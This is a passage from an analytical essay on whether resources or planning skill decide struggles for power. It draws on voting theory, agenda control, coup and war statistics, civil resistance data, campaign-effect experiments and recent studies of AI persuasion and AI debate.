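| Bloc 2 | B | C | A |
| Bloc 3 | C | A | B |

In head-to-head contests, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two blocs to one. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, so whoever becomes leader, two blocs would prefer one of the others.

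The chair holds a vote between two candidates and then puts the winner against the third. If the blocs vote honestly, the candidate who enters last always wins. The results change if the blocs plan ahead. When B faces C first, Bloc 2 can see that B would then lose to A, the candidate it likes least, so it votes for C, who goes on to beat A.

| First vote | Enters last | Winner if the blocs vote honestly | Winner if the blocs plan ahead |
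|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |
| A against B | C | C | B |

Each candidate appears once in each of the last two columns. A chair who knows the blocs' preferences can therefore pick the winner whether or not the blocs plan ahead, but has to choose a different order if they do.

The example also shows that a new option can change who wins. If only A and B were running, A would win. Bloc 2 can make B the leader by persuading C to run, provided the blocs plan ahead and A faces B first.

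### McKelvey's theorem

The cycle in that example depends on the blocs' particular preferences. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that cycles are much harder to avoid when a dispute has several dimensions, such as the size of the army and the level of taxes. In his model, each policy is a point in a space, and each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. He proved that if every point loses to some other point in a majority vote, a finite chain of proposals leads from any point to any other, with a majority preferring each proposal to the one before.

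With two or more dimensions, an unbeaten point exists only if the voters' favourite points balance one another in a very unlikely way. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. He also pointed out that a chain can end at a policy that every voter likes less than some alternative.

Dividing government posts is a simple example. Three factions each have one vote and 33 posts. The chair has no vote but keeps any posts the factions give up. Each faction votes for any proposal that would immediately benefit it.

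| | Faction 1 | Faction 2 | Faction 3 | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 34 | 34 | 0 | 31 |
| After the second vote | 35 | 0 | 1 | 63 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

Two factions gain from each proposal, so all three proposals pass, yet every faction ends up far worse off than it began.

According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), a chair can exploit such chains only if the chair knows everyone's preferences and voters support even a tiny improvement without considering what will follow. The chair must also be free to choose the order of proposals, their number and how much they differ. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally include the status quo in the final vote, which would limit the chair in the example to 31 posts. The paper also shows that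 when voters' preferences come close to having a stable centre, moving the outcome away from that centre can take an impractically large number of votes.

The theorem therefore shows that majority rule alone doesn't determine an outcome, but it doesn't imply that real assemblies keep switching from one policy to another. Fiorina and Shepsle note that even experimental committees with ample freedom to cycle did not seem to do so.

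### How the losing side invented the electoral college

*The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, by the political scientist William Riker (1984), uses "heresthetic" for the art of winning by changing the choice people face. Unlike rhetoric, which changes people's minds, heresthetic arranges the situation so that they accept a result willingly. A common method is to add a new dimension to a dispute, which can split a majority that agreed on the old one.

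His main example is the 1787 Philadelphia convention that wrote the United States Constitution, where each state delegation had one vote. Under an early plan from Virginia, the national legislature would choose the president, and the delegations approved this 8 to 2. James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania led a group that wanted the president to be independent of the legislature. They preferred a popular vote, but the convention rejected that 9 to 1 on 17 July.

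Their side then tried another approach. On the same day, the delegates removed a ban on second terms, and James McClurg of Virginia proposed, with Morris's support, that presidents in effect serve for life. The motion failed, but Riker thinks it was a manoeuvre. Many delegates feared "intrigue", meaning deals between politicians over who would hold office. The motion implied that if the legislature chose the president, there would be intrigue at every election unless the president served for life or for only one term. James Madison noted at the time that many who voted for it probably wanted mainly to alarm the other side.

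Two days later, Morris's group allied with the small states, which had just won equal representation in the Senate. Together they replaced the national legislature with electors chosen by the state legislatures. Delegates from distant states then complained about the cost of sending electors to the capital, and on 24 July the convention returned the choice to the national legislature.

A month later, John Rutledge of South Carolina, who was on the winning side, made what Riker considers a serious mistake. He proposed that the two chambers choose the president in a joint vote, which would deprive the small states of the veto they had through the Senate. The motion passed, but it revived the quarrel between large and small states. Morris took the opportunity to propose electors again, and the vote was a tie. The convention later referred the question to a committee in which Morris's group and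 its allies held a majority.

The committee invented the electoral college, which gave nearly everyone something they wanted. Electors would meet in their own states, so those from distant states would avoid a long journey. State legislatures would decide how to choose them, so a popular vote was possible. Small states had extra weight in the count, and if no candidate had a majority, the Senate would decide. The convention gave that power to the House of Representatives instead, with one vote per state, and approved the plan 9 to 2.

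Riker points out that the winning option did not exist until the delegates had dealt with most of the others. He also thinks that people invented new options because they expected to lose. The group that wanted an independent president could never get enough votes for its first choice, but it achieved much of what it wanted.

Riker also claims that the votes formed a cycle: the legislature beat electors in July, a joint vote of the chambers beat separate votes in August, and electors then tied with the joint vote. Mackie (2003), in *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, replies that this cycle appears only if one treats similar proposals as identical. In Riker's own account, for instance, the July plan had state legislatures choose the electors, while the August motion left open who would choose them. Mackie also stresses that supporters of electors dominated the committee, so its choice of electors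 needs no special explanation.

In another chapter of the same book, *New dimensions* (2003), Mackie concludes that cycles are rare and that Riker's other historical examples are mistaken too. In *Can Populism Be Defended* (2006), Dowding finds this criticism powerful on the historical evidence but less convincing on the theory.

Mackie's objection weakens the case as an example of McKelvey's theorem, but the electoral college was still a new option. The more important limitation is that Riker credits much of the result to Morris's skill, and admits he cannot verify whether Morris planned the manoeuvre of 17 July. The case therefore shows that a side short of votes can win by inventing a new option, but not that it could do so against equally skilled opponents.

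### Why rules give power to whoever controls the agenda

One reply to Riker is that institutions restrict the possible moves. In a 1979 paper, Shepsle examined three kinds of restriction: committees that divide the work, jurisdictions that limit each committee to certain subjects, and rules on who may amend a proposal. Together with people's preferences, these restrictions can produce a "structure-induced equilibrium", a result that is stable because the rules keep out the proposals that would beat it.

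Suppose three factions with one vote each have to set the budgets of the army and the police, and each prefers the outcome closest to its ideal.

| | Ideal army budget | Ideal police budget |
|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | 2 billion | 8 billion |
| Faction 2 | 5 billion | 2 billion |
| Faction 3 | 9 billion | 5 billion |

If the rules require a separate vote on each budget, the middle ideal wins each vote, so both budgets are 5 billion. No change to just one budget can win a majority. But a package of 6 billion for the army and 4 billion for the police is closer to the ideals of Factions 2 and 3, and would pass if someone could propose it. The result therefore depends on who decides whether to allow packages.

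Shepsle and Weingast's *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice* (1981) argues that real legislatures are stable because of restrictions on which proposals can be voted on, rather than because of vote trading or bargaining. These restrictions also make near-optimal play easier to define, because they shorten the list of possible moves. However, they give an advantage to anyone who can decide which proposals reach a vote.

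Well-advised voters can partly resist the chair if the chair has to fix the order of votes in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this protection can disappear if the chair chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

In the example with 99 posts, suppose the factions now plan perfectly and everyone knows that there will be exactly three votes. If the factions accept the first proposal, they will end up with 0, 1 and 2 posts. If they reject it, the chair still has two votes left, which is enough to leave them with 35, 0 and 1. Factions 2 and 3 each do one post better by accepting, so the proposal passes. The same reasoning leads them to accept the other two proposals, and the chair still gets 96 posts. (This assumes that when several proposals would suit the chair equally well, everyone knows which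 one the chair would choose.)

The factions could keep 33 posts each if all three rejected every offer. But in the last vote the chair can offer any two of them 34 each, and the factions can't bind themselves in advance to refuse, so this is another commitment problem. Real factions might well resist, since the offer gives each only one extra post and they may need one another's help next year.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, a sole agenda setter always gets her favourite outcome if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. In the standard model, this condition almost always holds when a dispute has three or more dimensions. It also holds if she can add money or favours to proposals, unless some voter has a veto. A chair therefore has reason to bundle issues together. She also has reason to set a deadline, because chairs have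 much less power in models where people can reopen a decision indefinitely.

So position matters more once we account for how institutions restrict moves. Some evidence from outside the models supports this. Ali and colleagues cite studies that found that committee chairs in the United States Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators who control procedure.

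This still doesn't establish the incumbent reading. The chair in the example gets 96 posts whether the factions plan well or badly, so better planning by everyone helps the chair only if the chair had been managing the agenda poorly. The person who controls the agenda may also have few troops and little money, and could lose everything to a faction willing to ignore the rules.

### Moves that a player has never considered

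Outside such institutions, one side may never think of some possible moves. Game theorists call a player unaware of a move if the player has no idea that it exists. This is different from thinking a move unlikely, because a player can't prepare for, or even assign a probability to, a move it hasn't thought of.

*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) models players who learn about moves through play. In one example, each of two players knows of a move that the other has never considered. Play reveals neither move, so both players stay unaware, even though both could do better if one told the other. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) points out that a game like this may have no equilibrium that players could reach through experience, because each discovery changes the game they think they are playing.

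A government might respond perfectly to every strike and mutiny for years without learning that it would be helpless if all the judges resigned. Its record would be evidence of near-optimal play only against the moves its opponents had tried.

These models show that unawareness can last, but not how common it is in politics or which side it hurts more. A government's lawyers may know of an emergency power that the opposition has never heard of. An adviser who knew history well would recognise many tactics that surprised people in the past.

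### Games that are too hard to solve

Even a complete list of moves might not make near-optimal play possible. In 1951 John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no practical method for finding one. *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) proved that finding an equilibrium in games with four or more players is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. These problems always have a solution, which a computer can find by following a series of steps from a known starting point, but the series may be extremely long. Other researchers soon extended the result to two players.

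A fast method for finding equilibria in every game would also quickly solve every other problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Daskalakis and colleagues take their result as evidence that people would need a prohibitively long time to reach an equilibrium in some games.

Two-sided constant-sum contests are an exception, because standard methods solve them quickly once someone has written out the table of plans. But the table may be enormous. A faction that makes 20 decisions in a row, with three options each time, has about 3.5 billion possible plans.

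The proof concerns the most difficult games of a given size, so it does not show that any particular struggle is hard to solve. It also concerns very precise equilibria, and a rough one may be easier to find. The proof also does not show that resources matter less when a game is hard. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, yet an extra knight nearly always wins a game between grandmasters. A hard game may even favour a rich faction that can pay for a longer search. The result therefore casts more doubt on step 2 of the argument, which assumes that every side can play near-optimally, than on the conclusion.

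### Would rivals find the same moves?

Someone who thinks resources are decisive could reply that if one faction's adviser can invent a move, its rivals' advisers can too. Riker's losers may have searched harder because they were desperate, but when searching takes little effort, the side that is ahead can look for the same moves and prepare for them.

This reply is only partly convincing, because one missed move is enough to cause a surprise. Suppose there are 20 moves that would let a challenger win, and each side's adviser has an independent 90% chance of thinking of each one. The chance that the challenger finds a particular move and the government misses it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The chance that this happens with at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. If both advisers find each move 99% of the time, that chance falls to about 18%. It would also be much lower if both sides used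 the same AI model, since they would tend to miss the same moves. But the government may also find moves that the challenger misses, so surprises don't necessarily favour the weaker side.

Rivals may also be unable to stop a move that everyone foresees, as with the promises and obscure rules that they can't copy.

Another reply is that new moves still take resources to carry out. This is true of many moves, such as forming a militia, which requires weapons, or starting a television channel, which requires money and a licence. But some of the most effective moves in Philadelphia were motions, which required almost no resources. Morris did need a seat in the convention and the right to speak and make proposals. A faction without that right may be unable to use an excellent idea, so this reply is strongest where one person decides what comes to a vote.

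Inventing a new move is most likely to help the weaker side when the stronger side is a coalition that agrees on the current issue but not on others. Suppose 60 of a parliament's 100 members form a government because they all want lower taxes. Of these 60, 25 also want an alliance with a neighbouring country, as do 30 of the 40 opposition members. If the opposition can force a vote on the alliance, the proposal will pass 55 to 45, and the government may break up.

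The government's adviser could predict all this and still be unable to make its members agree. The government might drop its objection to the alliance, but that would anger its other 35 members. Its best defence is probably to prevent a vote on the question, which it can do if it controls the timetable. If the opposition can collect signatures for a referendum, the government's majority in parliament won't prevent one.

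## What coups, wars, uprisings and election campaigns show

Researchers have counted the outcomes of hundreds of struggles for power, but hardly anyone has measured how well each side planned. The record therefore doesn't allow a direct comparison between struggles where the sides planned equally well and struggles where one side planned better. It can show how closely results follow resources, and a few studies come close to holding skill constant.

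### How often coups succeed

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, counted 477 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2017. Of these, 229 (48%) succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least ten days. Success rates in five other datasets they list range from 40% to 51%. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, used data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 and counted 376 country-years with a successful coup and 463 with a failed one, a success rate of 45%.

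Plotters usually start with fewer troops and much less money than the state they attack, so a success rate near one half seems to count against the predictive reading. But plotters choose when to attack, and they may wait until most of the army is likely to stand aside.

Coup attempts fell from about a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. Researchers disagree about what happened to the success rate. Baker and colleagues describe it as fairly stable. Pew Research Center (2017) reported that it had fallen, with only a quarter of the decade's 24 attempts succeeding. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, wrote that it had risen, and suggested that plotters had learned to prepare more carefully.

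Small samples and different definitions probably explain part of this disagreement. If 45% of attempts succeed in the long run, six or fewer of 24 attempts would succeed about 4% of the time by chance alone.

### Why the success rate may say little about regimes

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters launch a coup as soon as their prospects justify the danger, so coups' success rate measures the plotters' own risk and reward rather than the strength of the regimes they attack.

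Suppose a successful coup would gain the plotters *G* and a failed one would cost them *L*, both compared with staying quiet. If their chance of success is *p*, they should move when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If they move as soon as *p* reaches this level, the same fraction of attempts will succeed. When the possible gain and loss are equal, half of all coup attempts will succeed, however strong the regimes are.

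The success rate of coups can hide how much a regime's resources matter. Suppose plotters in two countries attempt a coup whenever their chances reach 50%. In the weaker country this happens every three years, so over 60 years they make 20 attempts and win about ten. In the stronger country it happens only once in 30 years, so they make two attempts and win about one. The success rate is about one half in both countries, even though the stronger regime's resources prevented about nine successful coups.

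In this model, harsher punishment makes coups rarer but more likely to succeed. If a ruler makes failure three times as bad for plotters as success is good, they wait until they have a 75% chance of success. Outsiders who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the ruler had become weaker.

By the same reasoning, it is hard to infer skill from success rates. Hale suggested that better preparation had made plotters more successful. If Capozza is right, better-prepared plotters would more often reach the odds required for an attempt, so they would make more attempts but win about the same share of them.

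Baker and colleagues' statistical model separates how much participants would gain from a coup, which determines whether one occurs, from the strength of the regime, which helps determine whether it succeeds. A country's characteristics had much clearer effects on the potential gains than on the regime's strength. This is consistent with Capozza's argument, but Baker and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They had less data on success, because they could use every country-year to study attempts but only the country-years with an attempt to study success.

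The averages in their data also suggest that a regime's condition does matter once a coup has begun.

| | No coup | Failed coup | Successful coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 1.9% | 0.2% | −2.1% |
| Years since the last change of regime | 16.9 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Index of measures to prevent coups | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.72 |

On average, successful coups coincided with shrinking economies and young regimes. Countries where coups failed and countries where they succeeded were about equally poor and scored almost the same on the index of preventive measures. These averages don't establish causes, since a successful coup may itself disrupt an economy.

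The two models also predict opposite effects when the rewards of a coup rise. Baker and colleagues adapt the global game of revolts. In their simplest version, the threshold is *b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the gain from joining a successful coup, measured in units of the loss from joining a failed one. If *b* rises from 1 to 3, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and coups succeed more often. In Capozza's model, plotters act at worse odds when the reward is larger, so coups succeed less often. Baker and colleagues assume that an attempt occurs whenever success would benefit the participants, regardless of the odds, whereas Capozza assumes that a small core group waits for the right moment. Capozza's assumption seems closer to how officers behave.

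Still, suitable values of *G* and *L* can explain almost any success rate, and nobody can observe either directly. Plotters can also misjudge their odds. An officer who expects arrest next week has little to lose by acting today and may attack at odds that a secure officer would reject.

### Position and firepower in coups

Singh, who described coups as a problem of coordination among officers, also compared success rates by rank. According to Hale's summary, generals succeeded almost 70% of the time, majors and colonels just over 40%, and junior officers and ordinary soldiers less than 30%. Majors and colonels directly command the fighting units, so direct command of troops doesn't seem to matter most.

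Albrecht and colleagues divided the plotters by political position instead of rank. Insiders, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76% of their attempts, compared with 29% for officers outside the political elite. Rank and political position often don't match. By another researcher's count, 49 of the outsiders' coups included a general and 40 of the insiders' coups did not. Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, was a colonel when he led a coup in Egypt as an outsider in 1952, and still a colonel when he led another as a member of the junta in 1954.

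This is some evidence against Sutton's suggestion that generals do better simply because they control more troops, since an insider without a general's rank presumably commands fewer. But the suggestion could still be right, because a defence minister can often give orders to the whole army. In Capozza's model, too, a plotter's weight depends on arms, command and closeness to the centre of power together.

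A more serious difficulty is that insiders may be more cautious. A chief of staff already has a high salary and considerable power, and would lose both if a coup failed. If he would lose about three times as much from failure as he would gain from success, he will wait for about a 75% chance of success. A captain with little to lose might accept 29%. Albrecht and colleagues found roughly these success rates, so the gap could appear even if position gave no advantage.

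Insiders made 191 of the 477 attempts, or 40%, although an army has only a handful of insiders and many hundreds of other officers. Individual insiders must therefore find the odds acceptable much more often than other officers do, even though they probably demand better odds. Some of this may be due to motive, since people near the top have more reason to quarrel over the top job. Insiders' large share of attempts is still the best statistical sign that position matters a great deal in coups.

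Insiders also carried out nearly two thirds of the successful coups. A ruler may lose the highest office to a colleague whose position is almost as strong.

Two cases from Turkey can be compared more closely because both involved the same large, strictly hierarchical army. In February 1962, Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital and at one point seemed about to seize the president's headquarters. But the chief of the general staff, the prime minister and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down. In March 1971, the top commanders forced Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel from office with a memorandum. They threatened to take over if he refused, but had not prepared to do so.

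In the coup of May 1960, by contrast, middle-ranking officers did the planning and recruited four generals late. They took the capital although the chief of the general staff was loyal to the government. Position is therefore a large advantage, but a determined group with the right allies can sometimes overcome it.

Esen and Gumuscu say in *Turkey* (2017) that Turkey's July 2016 coup attempt was weaker from the outset because mid-level officers led it, and that the plotters also made grave miscalculations. Esen and Gumuscu credit the government's survival partly to the ruling party's money and control over the media, which helped it bring supporters onto the streets. Resources and skill both favoured the incumbent, so we can't tell from this case which was decisive.

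In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, Albrecht likewise found that coups succeeded more often when the central military leadership supported them. He also found that measures to prevent coups kept rulers in office longer but did not remove the risk. But the Soviet plotters of 1991 had the support of the whole high command and still failed.

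These figures may not generalise to all coups. Orbach objects that Singh's data begin only in 1950, which leaves out many European, Chinese and Japanese coups, and that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Albrecht and colleagues found very similar success rates across world regions, which eases the worry about geography but not the one about earlier periods. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer suggests that plotters may be able to get their message out only when the army or the public already regards the regime as illegitimate. In that case, the regime's lack of legitimacy would explain some of the success that researchers attribute to the plotters' rank.

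Better advisers would probably change who attempts coups more than who wins them. A captain who now overestimates his chances would not try, which would help the ruler. But the ruler would be in more danger if a defence minister noticed an opportunity he would otherwise have missed.

### Wars and the measurement of strength

Political scientists have a standard measure of material strength in wars, the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The capability ratio is one side's index divided by the sum of both sides' indexes. A country with an index of 0.06 has a ratio of 0.75 against a country with an index of 0.02.

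Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. They used machine learning to build a measure from the same underlying data that was about ten times as good at predicting those outcomes.

Much of the poor performance therefore came from how researchers had combined the resources. A simple average treats steel and soldiers as interchangeable, whatever the opponent and the century. A more flexible method can account for a large army mattering only when the country can also pay for it. Adding up each side's troops and money may thus give a poor forecast of a particular struggle, even if resources matter a lot.

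However, an improvement ten times as large as a very small one can still be modest. If the ratio removed 1% of the error left by guessing, the new measure would remove about 10%. This would support the idea that resources influence disputes, but not that they nearly always decide them.

Selection also makes resources appear to matter less in these results than they actually do. A weak country that expects to lose will often give way before a dispute begins, as Fearon's bargaining model implies. The disputes that do occur are therefore disproportionately ones in which the balance of strength was unclear or the weaker side cared much more about the issue.

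### When both sides fight the same way

Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined nearly 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power. The stronger side won about 71% of them, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% after 1950.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft's "How the Weak Win Wars" divides strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which target its will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is an indirect strategy for a defender. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won about 76% of the time. When they used opposite approaches, as when a conventional army fought guerrillas, the stronger side won only about 37% of the time.

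Two skilled sides would not simply agree to fight in the same way. The weaker side wants to choose the opposite approach from its enemy, and the stronger side wants to match it, much as with the colonel and the president with one regiment. So the two figures don't necessarily show the effect of skill, with the 76% coming from wars between equally skilled sides and the 37% from wars in which the weaker side outwitted a clumsy opponent.

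| Stronger side's chance of winning | Weaker side fights directly | Weaker side fights indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side fights directly | 76% | 37% |
| Stronger side fights indirectly | 37% | 76% |

If both sides had to choose an approach in advance and could use either equally well, each would choose at random, and the stronger side would win about 57% of the time. It actually won 71%, which would require the two sides' approaches to have matched in nearly seven out of eight wars. On these figures, better strategy on both sides would have helped the weaker side.

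This calculation treats averages from very different wars as if they were the odds in a single one. It also leaves out what each side can do. A weak country with open plains and no sympathetic villages can't easily wage a guerrilla war. An army that can see what its enemy is doing and adapt might get closer to 76%, but armies are slow to change how they fight, and some governments will refuse to attack a population's will to resist.

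Unlike Arreguín-Toft, Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that weak sides often win because they are fighting for survival while a distant great power is not, so they will accept much greater losses. Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) argues that strong states do well when force alone can achieve what they want, such as holding territory, and badly when success requires the enemy to change its behaviour. In these cases too, a side's aims affect what its resources can achieve.

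Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found that governments had become much less successful against them. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline largely to mechanised armies. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and bring their own supplies have less contact with local people, so they find it harder to learn who the insurgents are. If this is right, some expensive military resources can make an army worse at fighting insurgents.

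Military skill can also determine how much equipment is worth. In the Gulf War of 1991, the coalition against Iraq lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Stephen Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that neither advanced weapons nor better training alone can explain such low losses. Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions, exposed the army to weapons that a more skilful defender could have partly avoided. If both sides had been equally skilled, the coalition's better equipment would have been worth less, unlike the extra knight in chess.

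### Why uprisings fail more often than they used to

In most uprisings, the government has nearly all the weapons. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the version of the argument in which armed force settles everything. Large unarmed campaigns tend to win by persuading soldiers, officials and business owners to stop cooperating. But people may choose nonviolence where they expect it to work, which would make it look more effective than it is. Critics such as Alexei Anisin have argued that the categories are too simple, because many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots.

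In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s. After 2010, they succeeded less than 34% of the time, and violent campaigns only 8%. Some of the recent insurgencies may need more time, since such wars often last many years.

One explanation is that governments have learned. They study uprisings in other countries, arrest organisers early, watch social media, call their opponents foreign agents, and avoid the public massacres that used to turn soldiers against them. Organisers learn from one another too. If governments now win more often because both sides have become more skilful, that would be the best historical evidence for the incumbent reading.

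However, Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the campaigns themselves. The average nonviolent campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements have also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation that put more pressure on a government. Social media lets people gather a crowd quickly without first building an organisation that can negotiate or keep discipline.

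On this account, the skill gap has widened because the opposition has not kept up with the government. The decline would then show how governments do when they plan better than their opponents, but would be little evidence of what happens when both sides plan equally well. The account also doesn't fully explain why violent campaigns have done worse too. Governments' learning, or the survival of the toughest regimes while weaker ones fell, could explain both declines.

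Another possibility, suggested by Capozza's argument about coups, is that phones and social media make uprisings easier to start, so people start more of them, including many with poor prospects. Suppose one decade has 40 campaigns, of which 65% succeed, and another has 80, of which 34% succeed. The success rate almost halves, but governments are no safer, because about 26 give way in the first decade and 27 in the second. Chenoweth counted far more new nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s than in earlier decades, so the falling rate overstates how much safer governments have become.

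Since then, protests have continued to bring down some governments quickly. In Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, prime ministers with large security forces lost power within weeks of the first big demonstrations.

### Why campaigns change few votes

Election campaigns come closest to a contest between equally skilled sides. In a big race, both parties can hire experienced staff, buy similar data and test their advertisements. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments from the United States, including nine new ones. Campaigns had contacted randomly chosen voters through visits, calls, letters or advertisements, and left others alone. The best estimate of this contact's effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero.

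Campaign contact long before the election could change opinions, but the effect usually faded by election day. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and votes on ballot measures, and sometimes in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who might care.

Cancellation between the two sides' efforts can't fully explain why the effect is zero, because each experiment measured the effect of additional contact by one side while everything else stayed the same. If both campaigns were already working hard to win voters and their contact was effective, additional contact by one side would still move some voters.

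Saturation would better explain why an experiment might find almost no effect from campaign advertising. Suppose a campaign's total effect grows with the square root of the number of advertisements a voter sees. The first advertisement has an effect of 1. After 100, the total effect is 10, and the 101st adds only 0.05. An experiment that tested the 101st would find almost no effect, although a side that stopped advertising would lose all 10. If both sides advertised this heavily, an extra dollar would gain either side almost nothing, but neither could stop spending without giving the other a large advantage.

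Kalla and Broockman stress a different cause, the party label that voters can go by in a general election. Most people know which party they prefer and have little reason to reconsider. Primaries and ballot measures lack that cue, but they usually have less advertising too, so both explanations predict larger effects there. Broockman and Kalla's study of the 2020 presidential election suggests that campaigns run out of new things to tell voters. It found that information about Joe Biden was more persuasive than information about Donald Trump, about whom voters already knew more.

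Equal skill has not made money decisive in elections. In 1994, Steven Levitt studied elections to the United States House of Representatives in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Comparing their contests removes the effect of lasting differences in ability and in the district. An extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate at most about a third of a percentage point of the vote. Earlier studies had found that challengers' spending had an effect about ten times as large, probably because good candidates attract both donations and votes.

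Money matters more in elections where voters know less about the candidates. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* that an advertising advantage has much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. A faction that can outspend its rival would therefore do better to contest a little-known post.

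Very close House elections show that holding a seat helped a party a great deal at the next election. Parties that barely won should be much like those that barely lost in popularity, money and skill, but David Lee (2008) found that the narrow winners received about 8 percentage points more of the vote the next time.

But in Indian state elections after 1991, Yogesh Uppal (2009) found that candidates who had narrowly won were less likely to win the next election than those who had narrowly lost. Incumbents can claim credit and attract donors, but dissatisfied voters also blame them. Whether equally good planning by all sides would protect incumbents therefore depends partly on whether holding office helps candidates in that political system.

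### AI persuaders

AI could make persuasion more effective than the letters and telephone calls in those field experiments. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI model that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the candidate the model argued for moved by about 10 points.

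Each participant heard from only one side, so these effects reflect an advantage in persuasion rather than a contest between two persuaders. The unequal American results suggest that giving two campaigns equally capable AI won't necessarily make them equally persuasive. Persuasiveness also depends on the facts available to each side and how firmly its opponents hold their views.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

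The large gains from training are mostly good for poorer campaigns, because adapting an existing model costs far less than building a larger one. They also mean that a campaign could have the same model as a rival and still use it less well.

Experiments in which people hear both sides are more relevant to a struggle between equally skilled factions. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman presented people with competing arguments about urban growth and about a rally by an extremist group. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it. A faction with more money can easily pay to repeat its arguments, but it can't always buy good ones.

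In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two copies of an AI model argued for different answers to a question about a story the judge had not read, and could support their claims with checked quotations. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

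When two persuaders were equally skilled, the one arguing for the truth had a large advantage. Political contests are seldom such a clear test, because voters disagree about values as well as facts and can't always check a quotation. Still, a candidate whose record stands up to questioning may benefit when everyone has a good AI advocate, even if their opponent has more money.

Campaigns would still have trouble reaching voters. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign has to get busy people to listen. Suppose two campaigns have equally good AI persuaders, and each wins over 3% of the people it talks to. If the richer campaign reaches 30% of voters and the other reaches 20%, the richer one makes a net gain of only about 0.3% of the electorate. That would change the result only in a very close election. The advantage would be larger if one side controlled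 a chatbot that most people already used every day.
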